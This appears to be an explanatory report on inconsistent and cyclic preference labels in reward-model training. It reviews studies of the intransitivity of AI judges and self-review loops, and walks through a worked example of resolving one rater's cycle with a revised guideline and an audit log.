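1. AI models label each pair by topic, by how objective the choice is and by how controversial it is. About a quarter of the pairs are subjective, and the researchers say that cycles and conflicting labels cluster there.
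2. A reward model predicts choices that people have already verified. For each one it gets wrong, the program finds up to eight similar pairs and sends them for relabeling. If the model gave the right choice a probability of 0.7, the program finds three.
3. For the remaining millions of pairs, the program keeps a label if it agrees with a reward model trained only on human-verified choices and with either a second reward model or a group of AI judges. The researchers also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs.

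People agreed with 86 percent of the labels the program kept and 92 percent of those it reversed. When two ordinary reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71 and 60 percent. The researchers also measured how often different labeling methods matched the human-verified choices.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
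| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures are good evidence that the process brings labels closer to the verified ones. The paper also presents them as evidence that the process resolves cycles, but they measure agreement with human labels, not the number of cycles. Counting cycles would prove little either, because the reward model trained on verified choices gives each answer one score, and labels that all agree with it can't form a cycle. The filter therefore removes cycles whether they are accidental or reflect considered judgments.

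The comparison behind the 93 percent figure also favors the AI-assisted methods. They resemble the process that produced the correct answers, since the people who verified the choices could use AI tools and followed set guidelines. The researchers acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences.

Human labels seem essential to the corrections. In a test on an earlier version of the data, adding reversed pairs raised the reward model's average score from 79.0 to 83.0 when human labels guided the process, but only from 74.2 to 74.5 without them.

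### How consistent AI judges are

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older models compare the answers of other AI systems. GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity on 4.0 percent of prompts when the three systems being compared differed clearly in quality and on 8.5 percent when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo broke it on 21 to 23 percent in every condition, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

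Much of the problem came from the models favoring an answer because of its position. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17 to 44 percent compared with picking an order at random, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles even when position didn't affect any of its choices.

Letting the judges declare ties or asking them to reason step by step increased the violations. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more intransitivity with step-by-step reasoning, although the reasoning made the judge more accurate. A developer who chooses the setup with the least intransitivity may therefore choose a less accurate judge.

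In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues audited six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described a person's tastes to each model and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

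Suppose a model predicts that the person would pay up to $400 for Flight A, which costs $300, and up to $460 for Flight B, which costs $340. B is then the better deal by $20, so the model should also predict that the flights would be equally attractive if B cost $20 more. If it instead predicts that B would have to cost $30 less, this implies that A is the better deal, which contradicts the first two predictions.

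Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. The two kinds of answer differed by more than chance in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favored opposite offers in 2 to 13 percent. The best-fitting set of values still left a typical error of 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels.

These differences persist in the averages, so asking a model the same question more often will not remove them. A developer should vary the form of the question instead. The audit didn't test judgments of AI outputs. It also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would be any more consistent.

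### Showing AI judges their contradictions

No published test seems to have presented AI judges with cycles in their own preferences and checked whether their revised choices were better. The closest is *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026), which had a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, judge whether an answer was correct, then judge translations of the same question and answer. When the verdicts disagreed, the researchers showed the model all of them, with its reasons, and had it judge again.

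Accuracy rose on all six test sets. On one, it rose from 67.0 to 72.9 percent when the model saw verdicts from other languages, and to 68.8 percent when it reconsidered without them. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 2.3 to 3.1 points on the two sets they were tested on.

Fu and Lu also report how often a verdict changed and how often the change corrected a mistake. If both rates are shares of all the verdicts in a group, about two thirds to three quarters of the changes were corrections when verdicts clearly disagreed across languages, compared with about half when they mostly agreed. Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the changes are corrections, so it was useful mainly for clear contradictions.

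Accuracy peaked at the third round and then fell, while agreement between languages kept rising. A developer who continued until the contradictions disappeared would have ended up with a more consistent but less accurate judge.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar loop for logic problems. The model can change its latest answer, weaken it or withdraw an earlier one. The program accepts any repair that makes the answers consistent, even if the repair introduces a new mistake.

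Reconsidering an answer without a contradiction to resolve helps AI models less than it helps people. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and five AI models to reconsider their answers with no new information. On multiple-choice math questions, people's accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent, while the models' accuracy barely changed. When inferring film ratings from reviews, people reduced their errors by 18 percent, while every model's errors grew, by 5 to 29 percent. People also tended to improve answers that AI models had written.

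Cycles may be harder to repair than disagreements between translations. When verdicts on two translations disagree, one must be wrong, and the reasons given may reveal which. Wu also found that AI judges tend to give in when someone urges them to reconsider. It is therefore sensible to allow an AI judge one neutral review, to test whether such reviews help on questions with known answers, and to send any important cycles that remain to a person.

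### One disputed triple

A user asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Answer A explains the risks fully but doesn't suggest asking a pharmacist. Answer B explains them less fully but includes that advice. Answer C says only to ask a pharmacist. A rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

After seeing the cycle, the rater keeps all three choices because different things mattered in different pairs. When the developer asks what those things were, the rater says that A was more complete than B, B was more useful than C, and C was safer than A. The rater adds that they would prefer A to C if A mentioned a pharmacist, and that they weren't sure whether the guideline required this.

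These replies rule out most of the options. The preferences are firm, so recording a tie would misrepresent them. Repeating the questions would probably produce the same cycle, and another rater would face the same unclear guideline. Dropping the triple would hide the problem, and using a model that allows cycles would preserve a confusion that the developer can fix.

The developer decides that answers about combining medicines must refer the user to a pharmacist or doctor, and that raters should compare completeness only between answers that do. The rater judges all three pairs again under the new guideline, with the answers in each pair switching sides. Repeating only the comparison of A and B would reveal which choice the developer expects to change. The rater now prefers B to A and keeps the other two choices, which gives the ranking B, C, A. A second rater, who hasn't seen the earlier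 choices, judges the same pairs to check that the new wording is clear.

| Log entry | Content |
|---|---|
| First answers | A over B, B over C, C over A, with times, screen positions and guideline version 1 |
| Implication shown | The exact wording of the screen, all three answers, and the software version |
| First response | Kept all three choices |
| Follow-up | Each question and the rater's reply in full |
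| Decision | Guideline unclear about referrals; version 2 written; who decided and why |
| Revision | B over A, B over C, C over A, under version 2 |
| Second rater | Their three choices, under version 2 |
| Used in training | The revised choices, marked "changed after new guideline" |

New entries should not overwrite earlier ones. The mark on the revised choices matters because the rater changed one of them to follow a rule and may still prefer A to B. If the developer later drops the referral rule, it can find every label that depended on that rule and go back to the first answers.
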